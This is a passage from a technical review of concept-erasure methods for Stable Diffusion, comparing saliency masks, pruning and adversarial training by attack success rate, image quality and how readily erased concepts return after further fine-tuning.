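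The study includes two comparisons that partly substitute for this test, both using the same forget images. Masks computed with random labels had an index of 0.674 with SalUn's masks on CIFAR-10, and Fisher masks had an index of 0.832. The selection is fairly stable for a fixed set of images, but these results don't show whether it would be stable for new images of the same class.

A class's mask also had an index of 0.395 with the retain set's mask, nearly the same as with another class's mask. They see this as further evidence against specificity, but it has the same problem, since both numbers are only slightly above chance. The low overlap does show that these classifiers are far from the idealized minimum, where the forget and retain masks would be identical.

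Finally, they report that SalUn's masks overlap with independently drawn random masks at the rate expected by chance, and conclude that the selected weights are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The overlap doesn't support this conclusion, because a random mask overlaps at this rate with any fixed mask, including a perfect one. The better evidence against saliency is that random masks gave the same recovery in the matched test.

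### How both studies can be right

Habbati and colleagues tested whether a forgotten class could still be recovered from a classifier's features, while Fan and colleagues measured the quality of generated images. A mask could protect image quality for the other classes without making the forgotten class any harder to recover.

The classifier study provides little evidence on whether the mask protects the other classes. It gives retained accuracy only for the versions that updated just the early layers. With the normal learning rate, their accuracy matched that of retraining, at 72% to 74% on CIFAR-100. Tripling the learning rate lowered it by three to six points. The study doesn't give the same figures for the saliency mask, the random mask or no mask, so we can't tell which of them preserved the other classes best.

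A generator may also be more sensitive than a classifier to which weights change. A classifier is right as long as the correct label has the highest score, so small errors in its scores often don't matter. The CIFAR-10 diffusion model builds an image over 1,000 steps, and an error at one step changes the input to the next, so a poorly chosen update could do more visible damage.

The retain set may also matter. The classifiers kept training on the other classes, which could repair damage wherever it occurred, while the diffusion model's loss gave its retain set very little weight. If this explains the difference, the advantage of a saliency mask over a random one should shrink as the weight of the retain term grows, which would be easy to test on a small diffusion model. Habbati and colleagues limit their conclusion to class forgetting in ResNet-18 and leave diffusion models to later work.

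### The missing test in Stable Diffusion

A brief search found no experiment in Stable Diffusion that compares a saliency mask with a random mask of the same size under the same loss. In a related test, *Sculpting Memory* compares a fixed mask with one that changes during training. The changing mask starts from gradients accumulated during a warm-up phase. At regular intervals, the program freezes some trainable weights and unfreezes the same number of frozen weights, choosing to unfreeze those with the largest accumulated gradients. The share of weights it exchanges falls gradually to zero.

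After the method erased ten Imagenette classes, a classifier still recognized them in 8.4% of the images when the mask was updated during training and 17.5% when it was fixed. Updating the mask therefore seems to help erasure, but saliency may not be the reason. An updated mask may let more weights change over the whole run than a fixed mask of the same size. Testing a mask that exchanged weights at random would show how much of the gain comes from changing more weights.

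Which weights a method sets to zero does seem to matter, since P-ESD's trained mask erased concepts better than magnitude pruning did while zeroing far fewer weights. But P-ESD trains its mask with the erasing loss, so this comparison doesn't test saliency scores either. It also doesn't show how much the choice of weights matters for fine-tuning, where the remaining free weights can adapt.

### Are individual images stored in particular weights?

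Stable Diffusion has memorized some of its training images and can reproduce them almost exactly. These images provide some evidence on where the model stores content. Two studies tried to remove them by pruning. *Finding NeMo* (2024) attributed the copying to specific neurons, and *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) pruned weights in the feed-forward layers. Both reported less copying with little loss of general image quality.

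Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption behind this work in *Finding Dori*. Hintersdorf had also helped develop NeMo. The team pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method, then spent 50 steps adjusting the text vectors given to the U-Net to see whether the pruned model could still produce the memorized image. They counted an image as memorized if at least one of ten attempts was a close copy.

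| Model | Copied from the original prompt | Copied from adjusted text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 98% | – |
| Pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda scores | 0% | 72% |

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the adjusted vectors described the target image so precisely that any model could draw it, using images that the model had not memorized. For these images, 50 steps produced practically no copies, and reliably reproducing one took more than 500 steps. The pruned models had therefore kept information about the memorized images and lost mainly the link from the original prompt.

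Their further analysis found no consistent location for this information. Text vectors that produced the same image could lie far apart and cause different activations. The pruning methods also selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same image.

These findings concern single images, and Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing one memorized picture of a car is a different task from erasing cars. A concept draws on many images and might be stored differently. The same mistake is still possible with concepts, because changing a few weights may stop a concept from appearing for the tested prompts while blocking only one of the ways the model can produce it. Kowalczuk and colleagues then dropped the assumption of local storage and fine-tuned all the weights while repeatedly searching for text vectors that brought the image back. This removed memorized images more robustly than pruning.

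## Image quality and resistance to adversarial prompts

A low attack success rate (ASR) against adversarial prompts is a good sign only if the model still generates good images that follow its prompts. A model that no longer draws people well, or that ignores its prompts, will also have a low ASR on prompts for nudity.

A low attack success rate (ASR), as measured by a nudity detector, doesn't show whether the erasure worked or the model became bad at drawing bodies. Suppose an attack gets past the erasure with probability $q$, and the model can then draw a recognizable body with probability $b$. The ASR is roughly $q\,b$. It is 7% when $q=0.1$ and $b=0.7$, where the erasure has worked, and also when $q=0.7$ and $b=0.1$, where the erasure has mostly failed and the model has lost most of its ability to draw bodies.

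To check whether erasing a concept has damaged the model's other images, researchers usually generate images from harmless COCO captions and compute FID and CLIP scores. Many of these captions describe people, so a model that draws people badly should get a worse FID.

### The AdvUnlearn comparison

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed early comparison of this kind that includes masked methods. It introduces a defense called AdvUnlearn and compares it with eight earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Four of SalUn's developers, including Fan, worked on the paper, so SalUn's results are unlikely to be due to careless use of the method.

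The table shows their results for nudity. The attack is UnlearnDiffAtk, and the quality scores are based on 10,000 COCO captions. A CLIP score of 0.311 here corresponds to 31.1 in the earlier tables. EraseDiff, which Wu and Harandi also helped develop, does not use a mask.

| Model | ASR (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
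| UCE | 79.58% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| Scissorhands | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11% | 233.31 | 0.180 |

In these rows, every drop in ASR comes with a worse FID and CLIP score. SalUn has the lowest ASR in the paper's main table, but its FID is twice the original model's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues moved Scissorhands and EraseDiff to an appendix because their FIDs were over 100. Both models produced similar images whatever the prompt, which makes them hard to attack but also useless as image generators.

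SalUn's FID is much worse than AdvUnlearn's, but its CLIP score is only 0.003 lower. AdvUnlearn therefore reduced how well images match their prompts by nearly as much as SalUn did. AdvUnlearn's advantage is in how realistic and varied its images are, which is closer to what FID measures.

For objects, the results look quite different. Each cell gives the ASR, then the FID.

| Erased object | SalUn | ESD | Scissorhands | AdvUnlearn |
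|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 62%, 17.38 | 60%, 20.95 | 6%, 68.02 | 6%, 18.06 |
| Garbage truck | 42%, 18.03 | 26%, 24.81 | 2%, 67.76 | 8%, 17.92 |
| Parachute | 74%, 18.87 | 58%, 21.40 | 24%, 55.18 | 14%, 17.78 |
| Tench | 14%, 17.97 | 48%, 18.12 | 8%, 57.66 | 4%, 17.26 |

After erasing churches, SalUn kept its image quality close to the original model's, but 62% of the attacks succeeded. After erasing nudity, it resisted most attacks but lost a lot of image quality. This suggests that much of its apparent robustness on nudity came from damage to the model, but that inference rests on two tasks, and the results for other objects partly contradict it. Garbage trucks and parachutes fit the pattern, since quality held up and many attacks succeeded. Tench, a fish, is an exception, because SalUn resisted most attacks with an FID of only 17.97.

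COCO may be a poor test of the damage from erasing tench. Its everyday photos rarely show fish, so a model could lose the ability to generate any fish with little effect on FID. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, erasing tench harmed the other Imagenette classes more than erasing any other object did. But SalUn may also have erased tench properly, and these figures aren't enough to tell which happened.

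Small differences in the object table mean little because each object was tested with only 50 prompts. SalUn and ESD differ on churches by a single prompt, and a rate near 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The gaps between SalUn and AdvUnlearn on churches, garbage trucks and parachutes are far too large to be noise.

### The same trade-off without a mask

Methods without a mask also become more resistant as they do more damage. AdvUnlearn itself was a response to this problem. It uses adversarial training, which alternates between searching for a prompt $c^*$ that brings the concept back and training the model to erase the concept for that prompt too. The loss for the second step is

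$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t,\tilde c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term is ESD's loss, applied to the adversarial prompt. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalizes any change in the model's predictions for a set of harmless prompts $\tilde c$.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried these ingredients separately, and also tried changing the text encoder instead of the U-Net:

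| Version | Part changed | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| Same, with harmless prompts | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adversarial training on the U-Net lowered the ASR by 30 points and raised the FID by 8. Adding the harmless prompts then restored most of the lost quality but removed about two thirds of the gain in robustness. Plain ESD on the text encoder has a lower ASR than SalUn but reduces image quality even more. Because ESD uses no mask, the combination of a low ASR and a bad FID isn't specific to masked methods.

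Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 in the final version had a similar effect, increasing the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 and the ASR from about 13% to 37%. A single ASR for AdvUnlearn therefore applies to only one setting. At $\gamma=0.1$, AdvUnlearn has a slightly higher ASR and a slightly lower CLIP score than SalUn, so SalUn would be better in that comparison if quality were measured by CLIP score alone.

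### What KSCU found for SalUn

In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared SalUn and Scissorhands with their method, KSCU, which trains only on the later steps of image generation. This team is different from the AdvUnlearn team, whose first author is also named Zhang. They used 931 sexual prompts from I2P, and NudeNet found 575 exposed body parts in the images the original model generated from them. UA is the share of these 575 detections that disappeared after unlearning. ANT is another recent fine-tuning method.

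| Method | UA (higher is better) | ASR (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 |
| SalUn | 100.0% | 4.2% | 67.9 |
| Scissorhands | 84.3% | 95.5% | 18.1 |
| EraseDiff | 93.9% | 52.5% | 19.8 |
| ANT | 99.9% | 5.3% | 25.4 |
| KSCU | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 |

SalUn again has a very low ASR but produces poor images, with extensive artifacts and large distorted areas. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the low ASR to model collapse and exclude SalUn from their robustness ranking.

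They exclude ANT for the same reason, but this exclusion is harder to accept. ANT's FID of 25.4 is worse than KSCU's but not far from the 23.7 of HiRM, which they keep in the ranking with an ASR of 61.5%. Excluding ANT also helps KSCU come first. There is no agreed FID above which a low ASR should be disregarded, so it's safer to show both numbers and let readers decide.

Another of their experiments shows that poor image quality alone doesn't explain SalUn's resistance to attacks. They trained ESD only on the first 70% of the generation steps, which set the overall layout of an image. Its FID rose from 15.4 to 69.7, slightly worse than SalUn's, but its ASR fell only from 73.7% to 57.7%, so it still resisted attacks less well than SalUn.

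So SalUn may have erased nudity more thoroughly than ESD while also damaging the model, or it may have damaged the model in a way that blocks these attacks in particular. The model had not necessarily become bad at drawing people, because SalUn's retain set consisted entirely of clothed people. It may instead have produced clothed people or distorted images in response to almost any prompt. COCO FID mixes together whether images contain normal faces and bodies and whether they match their prompts, so it would help to check these separately using harmless prompts about people.

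### Contradictory results for Scissorhands

The AdvUnlearn and KSCU tests gave opposite results for Scissorhands. It resisted 93% of the attacks but produced very poor images in the AdvUnlearn tests, while in the KSCU tests it produced decent images but resisted hardly any attacks. EraseDiff's results differed in the same way, with an attack success rate of 2.11% and an FID of 233.31 in the AdvUnlearn tests, compared with 52.5% and 19.8 in the KSCU tests.

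Zhang, Lin and colleagues say that they used the best settings from each method's original paper, but when discussing the results they don't explain the discrepancy. Different training settings or code versions could have caused it. Both sets of results fit the trade-off, since the model was badly damaged in one study and concepts were only weakly erased in the other.

Novello and Tonello's result for Scissorhands falls in between, with nudity in about a quarter of the images generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts. That is much better than the KSCU result, although Ring-A-Bell doesn't adapt its prompts to the erased model as UnlearnDiffAtk does. These results vary too much to give one figure for the robustness of Scissorhands. An ASR describes a particular trained model, which the method's name alone doesn't identify precisely enough.

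The KSCU team also trained Scissorhands on only the later generation steps. Its FID improved from 18.1 to 15.2, while its ASR stayed almost the same, at 95.2%. EraseDiff improved slightly on both measures. So some of the damage these methods do to image quality evidently adds nothing to robustness, and training on only the later steps can avoid part of it without selecting weights.

### Why FIDs from different papers don't compare

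SalUn's FID after erasing nudity was 25.06 in Wu and Harandi's tests, 33.62 in the AdvUnlearn tests and 67.9 in the KSCU tests. These results do not show a steady decline in image quality, and averaging them would be wrong.

To compute FID, an image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features. If the features of the reference images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, then

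$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

All four quantities depend on choices that differ between papers, such as the reference photos, the captions, the image size, the guidance strength and the number of generation steps. Using fewer images also makes the estimates of the means and covariances noisier, which makes the two sets look further apart than they are. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 got an FID of 16.70 in the AdvUnlearn tests, 14.64 in Yang and colleagues' tests of P-ESD and 14.04 in the tests of Forget It All.

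Comparing each method with a baseline from the same paper is more reliable. SalUn's FID was 15.4 points higher than ESD's in the AdvUnlearn tests and 52.5 points higher in the KSCU tests. The KSCU tests used 30,000 captions instead of 10,000, which should lower FIDs slightly, and ESD's did fall, from 18.18 to 15.4. SalUn's doubled, so the measurement method can hardly explain the whole difference. The two SalUn models were probably quite different.

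*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same FID (33.62) and ASR (11.27%) for SalUn as the AdvUnlearn paper. Two separate runs are unlikely to match to the last digit, so these figures are probably copies and shouldn't count as a second measurement. The *AEGIS* table also seems to combine two versions of AdvUnlearn, pairing the ASR of the version that changes the U-Net with the FID of the version that changes the text encoder.

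### Resistance with little damage

Li and colleagues report results suggesting that strong resistance to adversarial prompts does not always require the kind of damage to image quality reflected in SalUn's poor FID on nudity. Their method, also called AEGIS, uses neither a mask nor a retain set. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against three attacks, and left Scissorhands and EraseDiff out of the nudity comparison because of their poor retention. STEREO is another method designed to resist attacks.

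| Erased | Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | SalUn | 19.86% | 11.27% | 7.04% | 33.62 |
| | STEREO | 45.77% | 14.08% | 7.04% | 18.27 |
| | AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 |
| Church | SalUn | 75% | 62% | 70% | 17.38 |
| | Scissorhands | 32% | 6% | 0% | 68.02 |
| | AEGIS | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 |

On nudity, AEGIS resisted all three attacks better than SalUn did, and its FID was less than one point above the original model's 16.70. AEGIS's developers reported these results themselves, but even if the true figures were somewhat worse, they would still show that a model can have a low ASR and produce good images. P-ESD's results with zeroed weights also suggest this.

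The church results also show that damaging a model's image quality does not reliably protect it against adversarial prompts. Scissorhands had an FID of 68.02 and seemed almost immune to two of the attacks, but P4D still made it generate churches in 32% of cases. SalUn did poorly against every attack.

AEGIS protects other content by limiting how far the weights move as a group, without deciding in advance which ones may change. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta_o$ the distance the weights have already moved from the original model. If the next erasing step would take them further away, AEGIS adds a correction:

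$$g=g_e+\lambda g_r,\qquad \lambda=-\omega\,\frac{g_e^{T}g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2}$$

Suppose a model has two weights. The first has increased by 2 from its original value, the second has not changed, and the erasing gradient is $(-1,-1)$. An uncorrected step would increase both weights, moving the first further from its original value. With $\omega=1$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the corrected gradient is $(-1,-1)+0.5\,(2,0)=(0,-1)$, so the step changes only the second weight. AEGIS therefore removes the part of a step that would move the model further from the original. Scissorhands uses a similar projection to remove the part that would bring the concept back.

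Training starts with $\omega$ near zero so that erasing comes first, then increases it. Without the correction, the ASR on nudity rose from 8.45% to 26.24% and the FID from 17.43 to 19.84. However, most of the robustness comes from finding a text vector near the center of the concept's meaning and using it to set the erasing target. Without this step, the ASR was 52.11%.

All the results so far are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. On version 2.1, AEGIS's ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk was 26.76%, about three times its ASR on version 1.4. Li and colleagues didn't include any masked method in that comparison, so we don't know how SalUn's robustness would change on version 2.1.

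### Objects and styles in UnlearnCanvas

The UnlearnCanvas benchmark uses prompts that combine each of 20 kinds of object with dozens of artistic styles, such as a bear in the style of Van Gogh. Separate classifiers check the object and the style, so researchers can see whether erasing bears also makes the model worse at drawing other animals or at reproducing the styles.

The first three object rows and all the style rows come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who tested ten objects and ten styles. The other object rows come from *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which covers all 20 objects. "Same kind" means other objects when the target is an object and other styles when the target is a style.

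| Erased | Source | Method | UA | Same kind recognized | Other kind recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | KSCU paper | SalUn | 51.3% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| | | Scissorhands | 62.5% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| | | ESD | 68.6% | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| | SAEmnesia paper | SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| | | Scissorhands | 80.73% | 81.15% | 67.99% |
| | | ESD | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| Styles | KSCU paper | SalUn | 17.5% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
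| | | Scissorhands | 65.0% | 51.1% | 29.4% |
| | | ESD | 100.0% | 85.7% | 99.0% |

In both papers, SalUn preserved much more than Scissorhands did, but the results differ on how well SalUn erased objects. In the SAEmnesia table, SalUn has the highest average across the three object measures, 94.28%, ahead of SAEmnesia at 91.51%. This is a strong result for a masked method from 2023, since SAEmnesia is a recent method that suppresses a concept during generation and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the KSCU table, SalUn erased only about half of the object images and preserved slightly less than ESD did.

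The choice of objects may explain some of this, but probably not all. ESD preserved 98.9% of the other objects in one table and 55.78% in the other, so the ESD models must have been very different too. Results aren't comparable, even on a shared benchmark, if each team trains its own models.

In the KSCU results, SalUn barely erased styles, which is the opposite of its problem with nudity. The classifier still recognized the target style in 82.5% of SalUn's images, so the method's high preservation scores mean little.

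SalUn also lowered the quality of images of retained content, although most of the objects in them remained recognizable. When it erased objects, the classifier still recognized 93.5% of the other objects, but SalUn's FID was 47.9, compared with 26.1 for ESD. Scissorhands had the worst FID of the three, at 79.4.

Neither paper ran an adversarial attack on SalUn or Scissorhands in this benchmark. Cassano and colleagues did attack their own method, and UnlearnDiffAtk reduced its UA for objects from 97.6% to 57.5%. SalUn's good score for objects is therefore little evidence of how well it would resist an attack, especially as most attacks made churches reappear.

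### Is the mask to blame?

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that selecting individual neurons is a poor way to erase a concept precisely, because one neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts. It gives ConceptPrune as one example, but the argument could also apply to SalUn's mask.

But this doesn't explain why SalUn's images were so much worse after erasing nudity than after erasing churches, since SalUn used a mask for both. One possible reason is that the retain set for nudity contained only clothed people, so the training loss never directly penalized damage to images of trains, kitchens or dogs.

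The AdvUnlearn experiments show how much the choice of retained prompts can matter. The standard set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an object, after a language model has removed those likely to lead to nudity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried other sets of the same size:

| Source of objects | Prompts filtered | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
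| ImageNet | yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | no | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

FID hardly changed, while the ASR varied by 30 points. A broader retain set would probably improve SalUn's images, but it might also weaken SalUn's resistance and raise its ASR above 11.27%. Adding harmless prompts to adversarial training on the U-Net reduced resistance in this way.

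Still, a narrow retain set doesn't always cause severe damage. Neither SalUn nor Scissorhands collapsed in Wu and Harandi's tests, where the retain set also showed only clothed people. Their SalUn run was probably much shorter than Fan and colleagues', so tuning is another plausible explanation. The contradictory results for Scissorhands and EraseDiff also suggest that settings can matter more than the method.

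Nudity may also be harder to erase than an object. It can appear in a picture when the prompt doesn't mention it, and many different words refer to it. Li and colleagues found that after ESD had erased "nudity", the model's predictions changed clearly for "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". In the AdvUnlearn tests, changing only the first layer of the text encoder was enough to make the erasure of objects and styles robust, but nudity required changing more layers. A method that has to change more of the model's behavior is likely to do more damage.

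The breadth of the concept can't be the whole explanation either, because AEGIS erased nudity with little loss of image quality. It also doesn't explain Scissorhands' results in the AdvUnlearn tests, where image quality was poor after erasing each of the objects as well as after erasing nudity.

None of these comparisons included SalUn without its mask, so they can't separate the mask's effect from that of the loss, the retain set or the training settings. The missing comparison with a random mask and no mask could also isolate the mask's effect on robustness if researchers stopped each run at the same FID and then attacked the models. If the ASRs were about equal, the mask would have no effect on robustness beyond its effect on image quality.

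## Whether erased concepts return after further training

Relearning is the return of an erased concept when someone trains the model further. It can happen unintentionally. Many people fine-tune Stable Diffusion on their own pictures, for example, and a developer may erase one concept from a model and later train it on another.

The return of an erased concept can mean different things, depending on the images used in further training. Suppose a developer has erased churches. If the new images show churches, even a model that had never seen one would learn to draw them, so their return proves little about whether the erasure worked. It would be more useful to compare how quickly the erased model and a model trained without churches learn to draw them, but retraining Stable Diffusion for this is too expensive. If the new images show trout and roses, they contain no information about churches,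 so any churches that reappear must come from what remained in the weights. Pictures of castles are an intermediate case, because castles share towers and stone walls with churches.

### What a mask might change

SalUn leaves half of the weights unchanged, and these may keep enough of the concept for it to return quickly. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) gives some reason to expect this, since it found that images of an erased concept were still plausible under the model after erasure. Gao, Unal and colleagues had found that the features of a forgotten class stayed recoverable in classifiers.

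Scissorhands and the pruning methods discard the old values of the selected weights, whereas fine-tuning usually leaves weights close to their original values. Discarding the old values may leave less for further training to recover, but other weights may hold much the same information.

A small, concentrated change may also be easier to undo than a broad one, because further training has to reverse or work around fewer altered weights. The mask does not prevent this, since it limits updates only during erasure, and anyone who trains the model later can change every weight.

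Researchers have measured relearning in generators for SalUn and Scissorhands, but they have not compared it with and without the mask. How zeroing weights or updating a smaller fraction of them affects relearning is still conjecture.

### Training on neighboring concepts

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) took copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a concept erased and trained them on other concepts in turn. They tested SalUn but neither Scissorhands nor a pruning method. For each erased concept, they used a language model to propose ten others, from closely related to nearly unrelated. The list for golf balls starts with golf clubs, golf tees and driving ranges and ends with yoga mats and piano keyboards. The team generated 50 training images for each of the ten, using negative prompts and a classifier to keep the erased concept out.

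A concept counted as revived once two things had happened. The CLIP score had to come within 0.02 of the original model's, and a classifier had to recognize the concept in 30% of the images. The revival point is the number of concepts it took to get there. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives these figures for SalUn, as shares of images in which the classifier recognized the erased concept:

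| Erased | Original model | After SalUn | After 4 more concepts | After all 10 | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 0% | 35% | 46% | 3 |
| Van Gogh style | 98% | 15% | 56% | 70% | 1 |
| Cartoon style | 76% | 34% | 65% | 65% | 1 |
| Picasso style | 98% | 23% | 69% | 56% | 1 |

Golf balls returned about as readily after SalUn as after ESD, which had a revival point of 4 and ended at 54%. Van Gogh's style returned sooner after SalUn, but SalUn had erased it less completely.

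These figures mostly describe relearning from related images. If training followed the published list, the SalUn model was generating golf balls again before it had trained on anything unrelated to golf. It trained on golf clubs before yoga mats, so the later columns don't isolate the effect of unrelated images. George and colleagues also trained fresh copies on one concept at a time, which does separate the effects of related and unrelated images, and they report that erased concepts returned even with general or unrelated prompts.

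*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a newer defense, describes this result as a revival across all the methods examined, but the figures in the tables are less uniform. After all ten concepts, the classifier recognized golf balls in only 11% of UCE's images and 4% of the images from Receler, a method that adds small modules trained against adversarial prompts.

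### Training on other celebrities and objects

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including SalUn and Scissorhands but no pruning method. After erasing, they trained each model on randomly chosen concepts from the same broad category. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they used 250 images of ten others. After erasing automobiles, ships and birds, they used images of things like trout, bees and roses. They trained for 1,000 steps, usually with LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

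The table gives the share of images that showed the erased concept before and after this training. "Unsafe" covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% | 0% → 10.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% | 0% → 36.7% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% | 0% → 10.0% |
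| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% | 0% → 13.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% | 0% → 0% |

Scissorhands' result is evidence against the idea that overwriting weights removes a concept more permanently. The erased celebrities returned almost completely after further training, even though the new images showed other people. The erased objects also returned, even though trout and roses have little in common with automobiles.

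Suriyakumar and colleagues write that SalUn showed a large resurgence on every task, but their table supports this only for celebrities. SalUn had barely erased the objects or the unsafe content, so little could come back. Its score for objects before the extra training also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 53 points around an average of 83%. The Iron Man test used only five prompts, so a return of 10% there is based on very few images.

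After the extra training, some models occasionally drew an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one, such as an automobile in response to "airplane". The two saliency methods, SalUn and Scissorhands, did well on this secondary measure, with no such errors in 2,000 prompts. EraseDiff also made none, but even the worst of the other methods made them in less than 1% of cases.

Further training hardly changed the results for UCE, although for this method the team retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA. They suspect that UCE is stable because it edits the cross-attention layers directly. This is plausible for a celebrity, whose likeness the model generates mainly in response to the name, but UCE had left most of the unsafe content in place before the retraining.

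One of their experiments is relevant to whether a concentrated change is easier to undo. They applied ESD to the cross-attention layers alone, to all the other layers, or to the whole network, and measured how strongly a celebrity and Iron Man returned. Changing the whole network limited their return only slightly better than changing cross-attention alone. None of these studies varied the share of individual weights changed, which is what a mask controls.

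### What a linear model can explain

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyze a linear model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable if the new training data overlap at all with the erased concept. A version with one weight $w$ illustrates the argument and its limits.

Let $x_0$ be the part of an image that belongs to the erased concept, with an average of zero, and let the model predict the noise in it as $wx_t$. Erasing has set $w$ to zero. The gradient of the squared error is then

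$$\frac{dL}{dw}=2\left(w\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2]-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right)=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

This isn't zero, whatever the new images show, so training will change the weight. But a changed weight doesn't have to bring the concept back. If the new images vary along this direction with variance $s^2$, training ends at

$$w^{*}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

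With $s^2=0$, the weight becomes $1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, and the model treats everything in this direction as noise and removes it. The concept returns only to the extent that the new images contain it.

The linear model can therefore account for relearning from related images, but not for automobiles that return after training on roses. A more likely explanation is that many other weights in a real network still encode the concept. The linear model leaves these weights out because it assumes that erasure was perfect. The full analysis also has a technical problem, because its lower bounds depend on a measure of overlap that, as defined, is zero unless the erased concept and the new data both fill the entire space.

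### Longer erasing makes a return less likely

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, varied how long each method spent erasing. They removed Van Gogh's style from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that other researchers had tuned on UnlearnCanvas, and then trained it on generated images in the remaining styles. Their comparison includes SalUn and Scissorhands but no pruning method. Just after erasing, a classifier recognized the style in at most 2% of any method's images. After the further training, the shares were:

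| Steps spent erasing | ESD | EraseDiff | SalUn | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 100% | 39% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 91% | 98% | 9% | 12% |

This is the best result for saliency-based methods in any of these relearning tests. The style returned almost completely with EraseDiff, which has no mask but, according to Yuan and colleagues, also trains on retained images. However, the methods' losses also differ, so the saliency scores may not be the reason for the better result.

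SalUn's erasure was much more stable after more erasing steps. With the same loss and no images of Van Gogh's work in the further training, the extra steps reduced the share from 78% to 9%. All the models had looked almost equally well erased before the further training, so a good unlearning accuracy (UA) is weak evidence of a stable erasure. Fan and colleagues used only about 1,000 steps to erase nudity, so their SalUn model would be easy to undo if the pattern carries over to nudity.

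In Wu and Harandi's tests on classifiers, Scissorhands seemed to resist relearning much better than SalUn. In this generator, it had a moderate advantage after 1,000 steps and none after 5,000. The test may not be entirely fair to Scissorhands, because Yuan and colleagues describe its loss as replacing the unwanted images with others, as SalUn's does, whereas the published method raises the error on the forget set.

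But raising that error didn't help in Yuan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where Sfront, a method that raises it, was the easiest to reverse. The erased class came back in practically every image when it had been erased with 1,000 steps of Sfront, compared with about 80% of images when it had been erased with 10,000 steps of SalUn. The erasing runs differed so much in length because the researchers had to stop Sfront early to keep it from ruining the other images.

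### Zeroed weights

None of these studies tested ConceptPrune, P-ESD, Forget It All or SPACE. The pruning methods might do better than Scissorhands because they lack its repair stage, which is itself a form of further training, or worse because they change so few weights. SPACE edits the same matrices as UCE and might be similarly stable, but it alters them far more. *Roots Beneath the Cut*, a CVPR 2026 paper, reports that the positions of pruned weights can reveal information about the erased concept. It proposes pruning in a way that conceals those positions.

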